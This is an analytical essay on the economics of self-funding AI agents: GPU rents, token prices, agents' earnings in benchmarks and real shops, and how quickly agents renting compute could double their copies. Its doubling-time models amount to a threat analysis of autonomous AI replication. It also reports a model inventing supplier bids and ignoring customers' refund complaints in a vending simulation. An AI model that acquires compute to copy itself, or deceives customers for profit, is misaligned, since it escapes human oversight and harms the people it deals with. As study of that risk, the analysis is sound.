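An agent that buys tokens pays nothing while it waits for a web page to load or has no work, because the provider can use the GPU for other customers. The provider also has idle hours, such as at night, and has to recover their cost through the token price. But it can draw work from thousands of customers, while an agent with one GPU depends on its own stream of jobs.

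Suppose a company sells the same open-weight model for $1 per million tokens. An agent would have to use more than 2.74 million tokens an hour, day and night, for renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour to be cheaper. That is 85% of what the GPU in the example can produce. An agent that needed only 650,000 tokens an hour would spend 65 cents on tokens, about a quarter of the rent. Renting makes sense when the agent can use nearly all of the GPU's capacity, or when it sells the tokens, though that depends on what customers will pay.

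### Table of costs

Rents are per GPU per hour. The rows are based on different kinds of measures, so a difference between rows may not reflect a change in the market.

| Item | Cost | Date | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 | October 2025 | Survey midpoint | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, one-year contract | $2.35 | March 2026 | Survey midpoint | SemiAnalysis |
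| H100 | $2.74 | 16 October 2026 | Index of completed rentals | EconoTimes |
| H100, on-demand | $3.53 | 12–18 October 2026 | Median advertised rate, provisional | EconoTimes |
| H100, on-demand | $4.50 | From 1 October 2026 | Nebius list price | Asianet Newsable |
| H100 | $2.95 | 28 November 2026 | Implied price | EconoTimes |
| H200, on-demand | $5.40 | From 1 October 2026 | Nebius list price | Asianet Newsable |
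| H200 | $6.88 | 28 November 2026 | Implied price | EconoTimes |
| B200, on-demand | $8.50 | From 1 October 2026 | Nebius list price | Asianet Newsable |
| B200 | $9.52 | 28 November 2026 | Implied price | EconoTimes |
| B300, on-demand | $9.50 | From 1 October 2026 | Nebius list price | Asianet Newsable |
| B300 | $10.85 | 28 November 2026 | Implied price | EconoTimes |
| Blackwell, small cluster, short term | $10–12 | 25 November 2026 | SpaceX offer | IT之家 |
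| Board with eight H100s, new | $179,000 | Undated | Asking price | Hashrate Index |
| Server with eight H100s, new | $324,438 | Undated | Median asking price | Hashrate Index |
| Server with eight H100s, refurbished | $246,000 | Undated | Median asking price | Hashrate Index |
| Server with eight B300s, new | $544,280 | Undated | Median asking price | Hashrate Index |
| Power and hosting for an owned H100 | About $0.50 an hour | – | Assumed prices | Calculation |
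| A million tokens, mainly from Claude Code | About $5 | Spring 2026 | Average paid by one firm | SemiAnalysis |
| A million tokens from a fully used H100 | About $0.85 | October 2026 rent | Invented speed of 900 tokens a second | Calculation |

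## How much do agents earn from an hour of compute?

The amount an agent can earn from an H100-hour varies far more than the price of that hour, which differs by a factor of less than two between sellers. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published figures in 2025 that imply each of its GPUs could in theory bring in $12.91 an hour. The agent Sami, which publishes its accounts on the blog samiopenlife, earned about two cents for every dollar it spent on compute.

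Many agents buy tokens instead of renting GPUs, so their accounts list dollars spent on compute, not GPU-hours. Dividing earnings by compute spending makes it possible to compare them with agents that rent GPUs. An agent that earns $2 per dollar of compute would bring in $5.48 an hour from a GPU that rents for $2.74. The worked examples assume $6.25 for each hour of paid work and 80% utilisation, so average revenue is $5 an hour, or $1.82 per dollar of rent.

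### Selling a model's output

The simplest business for a self-funding agent is to run an open-weight model on a rented GPU and sell the tokens. Its revenue per GPU-hour is

R = tokens per second × 3,600 × price per token

A GPU that produces 2,000 tokens a second makes 7.2 million an hour, which sell for $7.20 at $1 per million tokens. The table shows how widely hourly revenue can vary.

| Tokens per second | At $0.50 per million | At $1 per million | At $3 per million |
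|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $1.62 | $3.24 | $9.72 |
| 2,000 | $3.60 | $7.20 | $21.60 |
| 5,000 | $9.00 | $18.00 | $54.00 |

The hypothetical server in the batching example generates 900 tokens a second. At $1 per million tokens, it would earn $3.24 an hour if it were never idle, leaving 50 cents after $2.74 in rent.

A model's speed depends heavily on software and changes quickly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* tracks a large open-weight model through its first six weeks in 2026. The model ran badly on AMD chips at first, but by day 26 AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times as fast. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for serving models, found that bookkeeping between steps was slowing the same model, and moved that work onto the GPU. An agent with its own server would have to keep up with such improvements, because each one would lower competitors' cost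 per token.

### DeepSeek's theoretical income

DeepSeek released figures for one day of its service, 27–28 February 2025, with the software in its *open infra index*. The service used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, the day cost $87,072 at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and the company would have taken in $562,027 if it had sold every token at the price of R1, its reasoning model.

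These figures are consistent with each other. The servers ran for 43,536 GPU-hours, which at $2 comes to exactly $87,072. The income also follows from the traffic:

| Tokens | Number | R1 price per million | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, already stored from earlier requests | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Read, new | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Written | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
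| Total | 776 billion | – | $562,100 |

The total is within $100 of DeepSeek's, and the difference comes from rounding in the token counts. The income works out to $12.91 per GPU-hour, or $6.45 per dollar of compute. DeepSeek's widely reported "545%" is the same result expressed as profit divided by cost.

In the day's traffic, a server that only generated output produced about 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per GPU. But roughly two in five servers were processing customers' input, so the whole service generated only 1,072 tokens a second per GPU. Using the higher speed for every GPU in the formula would overstate the number of tokens generated by 73%.

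DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than this figure, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. The company charged much less for its other model, V3, gave discounts at night, and let people use its website and app for free. The calculation also assumes that free users would have sent just as many requests if they had been charged, which is very unlikely.

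A small agent would probably earn less per GPU than DeepSeek could have. DeepSeek used about 1,800 GPUs on average and had its own software for spreading the load between them. It could also use fewer servers when traffic was light. It used 278 servers at the busiest time, and if it had paid for that many all day, its theoretical income would have been $10.53 per GPU-hour. An agent with DeepSeek's throughput would earn the $6.25 per GPU-hour in the worked examples if it sold every token at a little under half of R1's 2025 price.

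That may still be optimistic, given how far token prices have fallen. Customers get much the same tokens from any seller of an open-weight model and can switch in minutes, so the price tends to fall towards the costs of the most efficient seller, which is unlikely to be an agent with one GPU. Selling finished work could pay much better than selling tokens, because customers compare its price with what a person would charge.

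### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance work agents can complete to a professional standard. It contains 240 projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers, in fields including animation, architecture, audio editing and data analysis. Each project comes with the brief, the input files, the finished work, and the price and working time that the freelancer reported. The mean price was $632.60 and the median was $200. The median working time was 11.5 hours. An agent gets the brief and input files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept what it produces.

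The jobs are real, but no client pays the agent. Mazeika and colleagues credit it with the freelancer's price for each accepted project. In 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and was credited with $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Its six successes were worth an average of $287, less than half the average for all projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as files that didn't open or a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

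Results have improved quickly since then. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 does best, with 15.8% of projects accepted. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.) The agents now have more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves it or the project reaches its spending limit, which is $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two new models.

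We can use the limits to estimate whether an agent would have made money. The table gives the expected income per project attempted, first if accepted projects were worth the average of about $600 (the total divided by 240, slightly below the published mean), then if they were worth $287, as they were for Manus.

| Model | Projects accepted | Income per attempt at $600 | Income per attempt at $287 | Spending limit per attempt |
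|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $45 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $24 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $18 | $50 |

If every project used its full spending limit, Opus 4.8 would break even in the better case, and the other two would lose money in both. Actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety chose limits that most projects would not reach. An agent could also earn more per attempt by choosing its projects. If Fable 5 recognised and declined half of the projects it was going to fail, its acceptance rate would rise to 27% and its income per attempt to $164. Agents did best at audio, images, reports and charts in the 2025 tests, so some of this selection might be easy.

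Recognising bad work is harder. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. It approved 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human judges accepted 8.3%, so at least half of the projects it approved were unacceptable. The automated judge correctly rejected most of the bad projects, but more than nine in ten projects were bad, so even a small error rate let through as much bad work as good.

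The index also leaves out the work of finding clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could take over whole professions. A self-funding agent would have to win the job, answer the client's questions and collect payment, and it would have to cover the cost of every losing bid.

### Running a simulated business

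Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses, has published several versions of a simulated vending machine. In the first, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), some runs went badly wrong. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine, decided to close the business, and then sent emails complaining that it was still being charged fees.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of the benchmark. Over a simulated year, the agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees, and deals with suppliers who may deliver late or overcharge. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000 a year.

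Claude Opus 5 set a record in a 2026 contest between three models, with an average balance of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That is $1.28 per simulated hour over a year, less than half the hourly rent of an H100, although one GPU could run many such shops. The human estimate is $7.19 an hour, but it applies to a vending machine without AI competitors. Opus 5 also invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A real shop that did this would eventually lose customers or face legal claims.

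*Vending-Bench* balances may already have the cost of compute deducted. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, reports that agents write 60–100 million tokens per run and pay $100 of simulated money per million. They would then spend $6,000–$10,000 a year on compute. The agent with the best balance in the summary had $7,204, so it would have made roughly $2 before compute for each dollar it spent on compute, close to the $1.82 in the worked examples. The match is a coincidence, since Andon Labs could have picked any token price, and its simulated customers never lose interest in the shop.

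Whether an agent beats a cheaper alternative matters more to an investor than how much it earns from an hour of compute. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on a simulated network of vending machines, where every restocking trip costs money. Four of them did worse than a program that orders stock by fixed rules. Such a program uses almost no compute, so an owner seeking profit would have little reason to pay for those four agents.

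### Running a real business

Agents have done worse with real money, although they show signs of progress. The best documented case is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money in the first phase, partly because staff talked Claudius into discounts, and Anthropic concluded in its first report that it would not hire Claudius. By the end of the second phase, which used newer models and better tools, the shop's weekly losses had largely stopped.

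According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Adding an AI manager helped less. In one message, the manager reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by $63.55. The results show that an agent can sell goods for more than they cost, which is a lower standard than funding itself. Humans delivered the goods, filled the shelves and stepped in when customers tricked the agents. The shop also sold to a friendly market of Anthropic employees and didn't have to pay for its own compute.

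Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco sells to the general public. The company gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000 and took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. The shop had lost about $13,000 by April 2026, and in September Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that it was still losing money. Compute is a minor cost here. Luna pays its human staff $22 to $24 an hour, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), so one assistant costs about as much as eight H100s at $2.74 an hour each. A second shop would also need its own lease and large budget, so each copy requires far more capital than an agent that works online.

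Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini, runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona took $5,700 in sales in about its first month and spent over $16,000, some of it on setup and some on 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens alone, without any setup costs, cost at least as much as the café took in. On those days the café earned at most $1 per dollar of compute, before paying for coffee, rent or staff.

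Andon Labs chose these businesses to learn how agents behave, and PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the company doesn't regard the San Francisco shop as a commercial venture. An agent trying to maximise profit would probably avoid leasing premises and selling sandwiches, and look for work it could do entirely online, which is what Sami tried.

Sami spends $30 a day running its model. It earned $50 from a single job in its second week, building a bot for a client. samiopenlife reports that it earned nothing after that. Two publishing platforms closed its accounts and a third limited its posts. One marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and a listing on another brought no work. Better reliability on long tasks would not have helped much, because Sami had almost no tasks.

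Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, which relies on one thread on X, describes Sami as the survivor of six agents that each received $600, and as evidence that an agent can support itself. Sami's own figures suggest that it did not. The $600 and the $50 it earned would have lasted 22 days, and by day 79 it had spent $2,370, so somebody must have supplied at least another $1,720. Both accounts are unverified, and a single agent that spent much of its time writing essays is weak evidence of what the best agents could earn.

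### A model of an agent with an AI checker

A model published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 gives a much more optimistic result. In it, an agent sells tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours and charges what the person would, $6,000 at $150 an hour. A second AI agent checks the work before the client sees it.

The calculation begins with reliability. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. The Forum model calculates the chance of success on a task of length t, for an agent with horizon H, as

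P = 0.5^((t/H)^0.7)

An agent completes 50% of tasks that are as long as its horizon, and 16% of tasks four times as long. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, the exponent would be 1 instead of 0.7, and the agent would complete only 6% of the longer tasks. The lower exponent comes from Gus Hamilton's analysis of test results, in which agents that got through the early part of a task became less likely to fail later.

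The agent in the model has a 40-hour horizon, so it fails half its attempts at 40-hour tasks. The checker catches 45% of the failures and misses the rest largely because it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. About 64% of the work that reaches clients is good. An attempt takes 80 steps per hour of human work at 22 cents a step, or $704. Including the checker and discarded work, each delivered task costs about $1,003 and makes a profit of $3,923. In the Forum model, the agent and checker have about nine clients and make a monthly profit of $237,000, which is equivalent to 60 tasks a month. They earn $4.91 per dollar of compute.

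The pair first has to set up its business, with a web presence, a way to take payments and a supply of clients. In the Forum model, this is a 160-hour task that the agent completes in 16% of attempts. Elsewhere, the Forum model assumes that an AI model with a 40-hour horizon will cost 50 cents a step. At that price, each attempt costs $6,400. The agent needs 6.2 attempts on average, so the expected setup cost is about $40,000. At a profit of $237,000 a month, or $7,900 a day, the pair recovers that in about five days.

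By the 0.69 rule, the number of pairs would then double every three and a half days. But capital would soon stop limiting growth. After ten doublings, or five weeks, about a thousand pairs would need 9,000 clients, each buying six or seven week-long tasks a month. Even the first pair would probably need more than five days to find its nine clients, however quickly it could pay for the computing.

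#### Testing the time horizon

The Forum model starts from a horizon of 5 hours in February 2026 and doubles it every seven months, reaching 40 hours in November 2027. The starting value was too low, because METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at about 12 hours. From 12 hours, horizons would have reached 40 hours in July 2026 if they continued to double every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). If they doubled every seven months, they would reach 40 hours in February 2027. METR can't yet confirm either date, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

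An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete the 160-hour setup in 1.4% of attempts, compared with 0.04% for an agent with a 5-hour horizon. It would need about 70 attempts on average, which is expensive but no longer implausible. The Forum model's value for this input was therefore too pessimistic.

The formula overestimates how often agents complete freelance work. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, it predicts a 51% chance of completing an 11.5-hour project, the median length in the Remote Labor Index. Opus 4.6 completed 4.2% of the projects in the index. METR's tasks are mainly in software, where an agent can often run its code to find out whether it works, but it is much harder for an agent to test whether a client will like an animation.

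The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success on the index didn't fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Agents couldn't do some short jobs, like transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes. For this kind of work, a time horizon is a poor guide to earnings, and an agent might earn more from large projects, since they pay more for about the same chance of success.

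#### Testing the price and the costs

The Forum model has other generous inputs. It calculates profit using a cost of 22 cents a step, but elsewhere it uses 50 cents a step for an AI model of the same ability. Its revenue per delivered task is $4,926, or 82% of the price, although only 64% of the work is good. This implies that clients pay for about half of the bad work, presumably because they don't notice the problems.

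The table changes these inputs and keeps 60 deliveries a month and a setup cost of $40,000.

| Change to the model | Revenue per delivered task | Cost | Profit | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,926 | $1,003 | $3,923 | 5 days |
| Each step costs 50 cents | $4,926 | $2,280 | $2,646 | 7.5 days |
| Clients pay only for good work | $3,871 | $1,003 | $2,868 | 7 days |
| Clients pay only for good work, and 15.8% of attempts succeed | $1,529 | $1,251 | $278 | 71 days |
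| The price is $22 per human hour | $719 | $1,003 | −$284 | Never |

A success rate like Fable 5's makes the payback period 14 times as long. That estimate is optimistic, because three quarters of the delivered work would be bad and few clients would keep ordering a combined 60 tasks a month. The model's checker catches 45% of failures, which is probably worse than a real one could do, since the Center for AI Safety's automated judge caught roughly 80 to 90%. A better checker would protect the agent's reputation, but it couldn't make failed work sellable.

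The price of the work matters most. The $150 an hour in the Forum model is the full cost of a skilled employee, including benefits and overheads. In the Remote Labor Index, the mean price divided by the mean working time is about $22 an hour. At that rate, a 40-hour task would sell for $876, which is less than it costs the pair to deliver, even if half of all attempts succeed. An agent with no reputation would compete with freelancers at their prices, and it would have to cut its compute bill or find better-paid work before it could buy a copy.

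## How fast could agents that rent compute multiply?

If an agent earned an average of $5.00 an hour from a rented H100, the number of its copies could double about every six and a half days. The $5.00 is an assumption (80% utilisation at $6.25 per paid hour), and it is well above what agents like Sami and Mona have earned for the same spending on compute. The rent of $2.74 an hour is better supported because it is the October price of completed rentals reported in EconoTimes.

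The rest of the reference case follows from these two numbers, a week's rent in advance and an assumed $50 for setting up each copy:

- **Margin:** $5.00 − $2.74 = $2.26 an hour.
- **Capital per copy:** 168 hours × $2.74 + $50 = $510.
- **Payback period:** $510 ÷ $2.26 = 226 hours, or 9.4 days.
- **Doubling time:** 0.69 × 9.4 = 6.5 days.

The last step assumes that the copies pool their earnings. If each copy saved separately to pay for a new one, the population would double every 9.4 days.

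The calculation also treats the week's rent as a deposit that each copy keeps with its provider for as long as it runs, while paying for every hour separately. If the provider instead billed on the first day of each week, the prepaid balance would run down between bills, less money would sit idle, and the doubling time would be about 4.1 days. The reference case's payment terms are therefore slightly conservative, although its revenue assumption is generous.

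### Changing one input at a time

Each row of this table changes one input and leaves the others as they are in the reference case.

| Change | Average revenue per hour | Rent per hour | Margin per hour | Capital per copy | Payback (days) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $2.74 | $2.26 | $510 | 9.4 | 6.5 |
| Utilisation of 90% | $5.63 | $2.74 | $2.89 | $510 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
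| Utilisation of 60% | $3.75 | $2.74 | $1.01 | $510 | 21.1 | 14.6 |
| Utilisation of 50% | $3.13 | $2.74 | $0.39 | $510 | 55.2 | 38.3 |
| Rent of $3.53 | $5.00 | $3.53 | $1.47 | $643 | 18.2 | 12.6 |
| Rent of $4.50 | $5.00 | $4.50 | $0.50 | $806 | 67.2 | 46.6 |
| Setup cost of $1,000 | $5.00 | $2.74 | $2.26 | $1,460 | 26.9 | 18.7 |

When utilisation falls from 80% to 60%, revenue falls by a quarter but the margin falls by more than half, because the rent stays the same. In the reference case, revenue is 2.2 times the margin, so a 1% fall in revenue cuts the margin by 2.2%. At 50% utilisation, revenue is eight times the margin, and the same fall cuts it by 8%. The agent breaks even when its GPU does paid work 44% of the time ($2.74 divided by $6.25). Below that, it loses money and never buys a copy.

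Higher rent slows growth by reducing the margin and by making the prepaid week more expensive. The $2.74 index had risen 4.6% in 30 days, according to EconoTimes. That increase would have lengthened the doubling time by about 10%, from 5.9 days to 6.5. Nebius raised its H100 price by 17% in October, from $3.85 to $4.50, Asianet Newsable reported. For an agent with $5.00 of revenue, that would have cut the margin from $1.15 to $0.50 and lengthened the doubling time from 17.5 days to 46.6.

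A rent increase can also end growth. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells blocks of GPU time that customers reserve and pay for in advance. Its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives an example from March 2025 in which an H100 in Ohio costs $3.93 an hour. In the 2026 price list that was due for an update in October, the same GPU costs $5.19. At the older price, the agent would double its copies every 19 days. At the newer price, it would pay $872 for a week of GPU time and earn only $840. In London or Tokyo, where AWS charges $4.72, it would still make a profit of 28 cents an hour and double in 87 days.

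Since January, rents have risen 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, compared with 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Another 35% increase from $2.74 would lengthen the doubling time to about 15 days, and an 83% increase would eliminate the margin.

Setup cost has a smaller effect on doubling time because it changes only the capital. Raising it 20-fold, from $50 to $1,000, less than triples the doubling time. But $50 would be far too low if each copy had to win its own customers before it could earn. The optimistic model on the Effective Altruism Forum implied a cost of about $40,000 to set up a business from nothing. With that setup cost and a margin of $2.26 an hour, a population would take 17 months to double.

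### The margin needed for a given doubling time

Since nobody knows what a successful agent would earn, it is useful to run the calculation backwards and find the margin that a given speed requires. Rearranging the doubling-time formula gives the margin for a doubling time of D hours:

m = K × ln 2 / D

For a doubling time of 30 days, or 720 hours, the agent would have to earn $0.49 an hour more than its rent ($510 × 0.693 / 720). Its total earnings would have to be $3.23 an hour, 18% above the rent.

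| Doubling time | Margin needed per hour | Margin as a share of rent | Utilisation needed at $6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $2.11 | 77% | 77.5% |
| 14 days | $1.05 | 38% | 60.7% |
| 30 days | $0.49 | 18% | 51.7% |
| 90 days | $0.16 | 6% | 46.5% |
| 1 year | $0.04 | 1.5% | 44.5% |

Going from no growth to doubling every month takes only about eight more percentage points of utilisation. The hard part is therefore covering the rent, and an agent that can do so is already close to growing quickly. Sami's earnings of two cents per dollar of compute would have to rise about fiftyfold to break even, but then only another 18% to double monthly.

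To double every month, an agent would need to earn about $543 a week for each GPU, of which $460 would go to rent. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would not cover the rent on one H100.

A margin of 49 cents an hour would also be fragile. It comes to about $12 a day, while a day without paid work costs $78 in lost revenue, more than six days of profit. An agent that spent every dollar on new copies would soon have a bad week and run out of money. Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to keep reserves against failures and uneven income. If each copy in the reference case had to hold an extra 30 days' rent, the capital per copy would rise to $2,483 and the doubling time to 32 days. That reserve would slow growth about as much as cutting the margin from $2.26 to 46 cents.

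### Renting a newer chip

The B200 is much faster than the H100, but the agent needs to turn that speed into revenue. At the late-November price of $9.52 an hour in EconoTimes, a week's rent plus $50 comes to $1,649. If the agent still earned $5.00 an hour, it would lose $4.52 an hour. Its earnings might stay at that level if it had one stream of small jobs, since finishing them sooner doesn't bring in more customers.

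| Revenue compared with an H100 | Average revenue per hour | Margin per hour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $5.00 | −$4.52 | Never |
| Twice as much | $10.00 | $0.48 | 99 days |
| Three times as much | $15.00 | $5.48 | 8.7 days |
| Four times as much | $20.00 | $10.48 | 4.5 days |

The B200 needs to earn 1.9 times as much as the H100 to break even, and about 3.4 times as much to match the H100's doubling time of 6.5 days. An efficient seller of tokens might manage this easily, unless competitors with B200s cut their prices as their output rises. AWS charges $12.36 an hour for a reserved B200, so even revenue of $10.00 an hour would leave a loss at that price.

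### Models that need eight GPUs

If a model needs a whole server of eight GPUs and earns the same amount per GPU, every dollar amount is eight times that in the reference case, so the doubling time stays at 6.5 days. A new server needs $4,083 up front, including eight times the setup cost, and makes a margin of $18.08 an hour. One server probably wouldn't need eight setups, and if it needed only one, at $50, the doubling time would fall to 6.0 days.

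This works because rent is usually proportional to the number of GPUs. In Virginia, for instance, AWS charges $5.19 per GPU-hour whether the customer reserves one H100 or eight.

The start is slower, however. An agent running a smaller model on one H100 would take 75 days to save up for the server. The first doubling also takes longer, because an agent with a single server has to save for 9.4 days before it can add another, while eight separate one-GPU copies that pool their earnings become sixteen in 6.8 days.

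### Paying more rent in advance

The reference case requires a week's rent up front, but some providers require much less and others much more. Runpod, a cloud company, bills by the second and lets a customer start an on-demand machine with one hour's credit. Nishball, Cheang and Fong knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals in July 2026, and some of these wanted the whole year's rent in advance (*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, 2026).

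The table applies different terms to an agent that earns $5.00 an hour. The one-year rows use the March contract price of $2.35, and the others use $2.74. All rows include $50 for setup.

| Terms | Cash needed per copy | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour in advance | $53 | 16 hours |
| One week in advance | $510 | 6.5 days |
| One-year contract, 25% in advance | $5,197 | 47 days |
| Four months' rent as deposit and advance payment | $8,051 | 103 days |
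| One-year contract, all in advance | $20,636 | 144 days |

The two one-year rows allow for the rent the agent no longer has to pay during the year. If it pays for the whole year in advance, it can spend all $5.00 an hour on new copies, and it recovers its money in 172 days. The doubling time is more than 0.69 times this payback period, because each copy loses its GPU when the contract ends unless another year is paid for.

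The four-month terms come from offers in China. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* describes a five-year H200 contract with a deposit of two months' rent and another two months in advance. At 132,000 yuan a month, a renter would pay 528,000 yuan, or about $79,000, before one server earned anything. Small customers don't necessarily get easier terms. An offer of three servers with the H20, a less powerful chip, required one month's deposit and three months' payment, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H20 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Lower Bound Loosens, Inference Resources Expand via Direct Contracts*.

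Even at the advertised rate of $3.53, agents that rent by the week have a doubling time of 12.6 days, compared with 47 days under the cheaper one-year contract with 25% paid in advance.

### Customers who pay late

So far we have assumed that customers pay as soon as the GPU does the work. Business customers often take 30 days or more to pay, while the seller's own bills fall due quickly, according to the Edward Lowe Foundation's *How to Analyze Cash Flow to Find Your Ideal Growth Rate*. A profitable company can run out of cash this way if it grows too fast, as Churchill and Mullins point out in an article reprinted in *The Handbook of Financing Growth* (Marks, Robbins and colleagues, 2009). To calculate how fast a company can afford to grow, Churchill and Mullins use how long its cash is tied up before customers pay, how much cash it needs for each dollar of sales, and how much cash each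 dollar of sales generates.

The same reasoning works for copies. Suppose customers pay d days after the work. The money that arrives today is for work that the population did d days ago, when it was smaller. If the population grows at rate r, it was then e^(−rd) times its present size. Rent, however, is due for all the copies running now. The cash left for each copy must pay for growth at rate r, so

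uR e^(−rd) − c = Kr

with revenue, rent and growth all measured per day. In the reference case, uR is $120 a day, c is $65.76 and K is $510. There is no simple formula for r, but a computer or a few guesses will find it.

If agents wait 30 days to be paid, r is 1.6% a day, so the doubling time is 43 days instead of 6.5. As a check, a population growing at that rate was 62% of its present size 30 days ago, so it now receives about $74 a day for each current copy, although each copy does $120 worth of work a day. After $65.76 in rent, $8.23 is left, which is 1.6% of the price of a new copy.

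| Payment delay | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 days |
| 1 day | 8.0 days |
| 7 days | 15.8 days |
| 14 days | 24.2 days |
| 30 days | 43 days |
| 60 days | 78 days |

Making copies cheaper to start would not speed up growth much if customers paid 30 days late. Even if a new copy cost nothing to start, the population would need 35 days to double, because any faster growth would make today's rent larger than the payments for last month's work. Late payment slows growth more when margins are thin. An agent with a margin of 49 cents would double its copies every 30 days if customers paid at once, but every 158 days if they paid a month late.

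The first copy also needs enough cash to cover its rent until its first payment arrives. With a 30-day wait, that rent is about $1,970, on top of the original $510. The equation leaves out this extra cash because it describes a population that is already growing steadily.

Customers who pay early, by contrast, speed up growth. A week of a GPU's work, paid for in advance, would bring in $840, which is more than the $510 a new copy costs. The agent could then pay for each copy with that copy's first order and would need no savings to grow.

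### Buying tokens instead

An agent that buys tokens avoids most of these up-front costs. OpenAI sells prepaid credit with a minimum purchase of $5, and DigitalOcean's *How to Manage Serverless Inference Prepayment* requires only a positive balance or promotional credits. The agent also pays nothing for idle hours, so its margin is

m = u(R − v)

where v is the cost of the tokens it uses in an hour of paid work. As long as v is less than R, the margin is positive at any utilisation. Low utilisation makes the agent earn slowly, but it doesn't make the agent lose money.

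To compare the two fairly, suppose that v is $3.43. An hour of paid work costs that much for a renter whose GPU is busy 80% of the time, so both kinds of agent have the same margin at that point.

| Utilisation | Margin per hour when renting | Margin per hour when buying tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.51 | $2.83 |
| 80% | $2.26 | $2.26 |
| 60% | $1.01 | $1.70 |
| 40% | −$0.24 | $1.13 |
| 20% | −$1.49 | $0.57 |

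Most new agents probably have long gaps between jobs, so they would do better to buy tokens. The actual value of v could be much lower or higher. Qu and colleagues note that MiniMax reports its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, while agent frameworks such as OpenClaw can use so many tokens that they become very expensive.

With $50 for setup and $5 of credit, a token-buying copy costs $55. At 80% utilisation, the formula gives a doubling time of 17 hours. At 20%, when a renter would be losing money, it gives 2.8 days. These numbers are hard to take literally, because an agent that is idle for most of the day gains nothing by opening another account unless the new copy can find new customers. The formula assumes that it can, and the results here depend almost entirely on that assumption.

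Late payment would still slow the token buyer, because it has to pay for tokens when it uses them, even if its customer pays later. With a 30-day wait for payment and 80% utilisation, its doubling time would rise from 17 hours to 35 days, which is not much shorter than the renter's 43 days.

### What limits a profitable renter

Capital rarely limits an agent that rents compute by the hour or the week and makes a clear profit. Such an agent can usually afford another copy within days or weeks, and then has to find a GPU and enough work to keep the copy busy. Capital does limit growth if the margin is only a few cents, if the provider requires months of rent in advance, or if customers pay late.

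An agent with enough money to rent a GPU may still not get one. In July 2026, Nishball and colleagues described startups with plenty of cash that rented fewer GPUs than they needed and often had to accept start dates far in the future. In December, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) cited Aran Khanna of the company Archera as saying that AI was forcing customers into multiyear GPU commitments. If a shortage leaves only long contracts, capital can again become the constraint.

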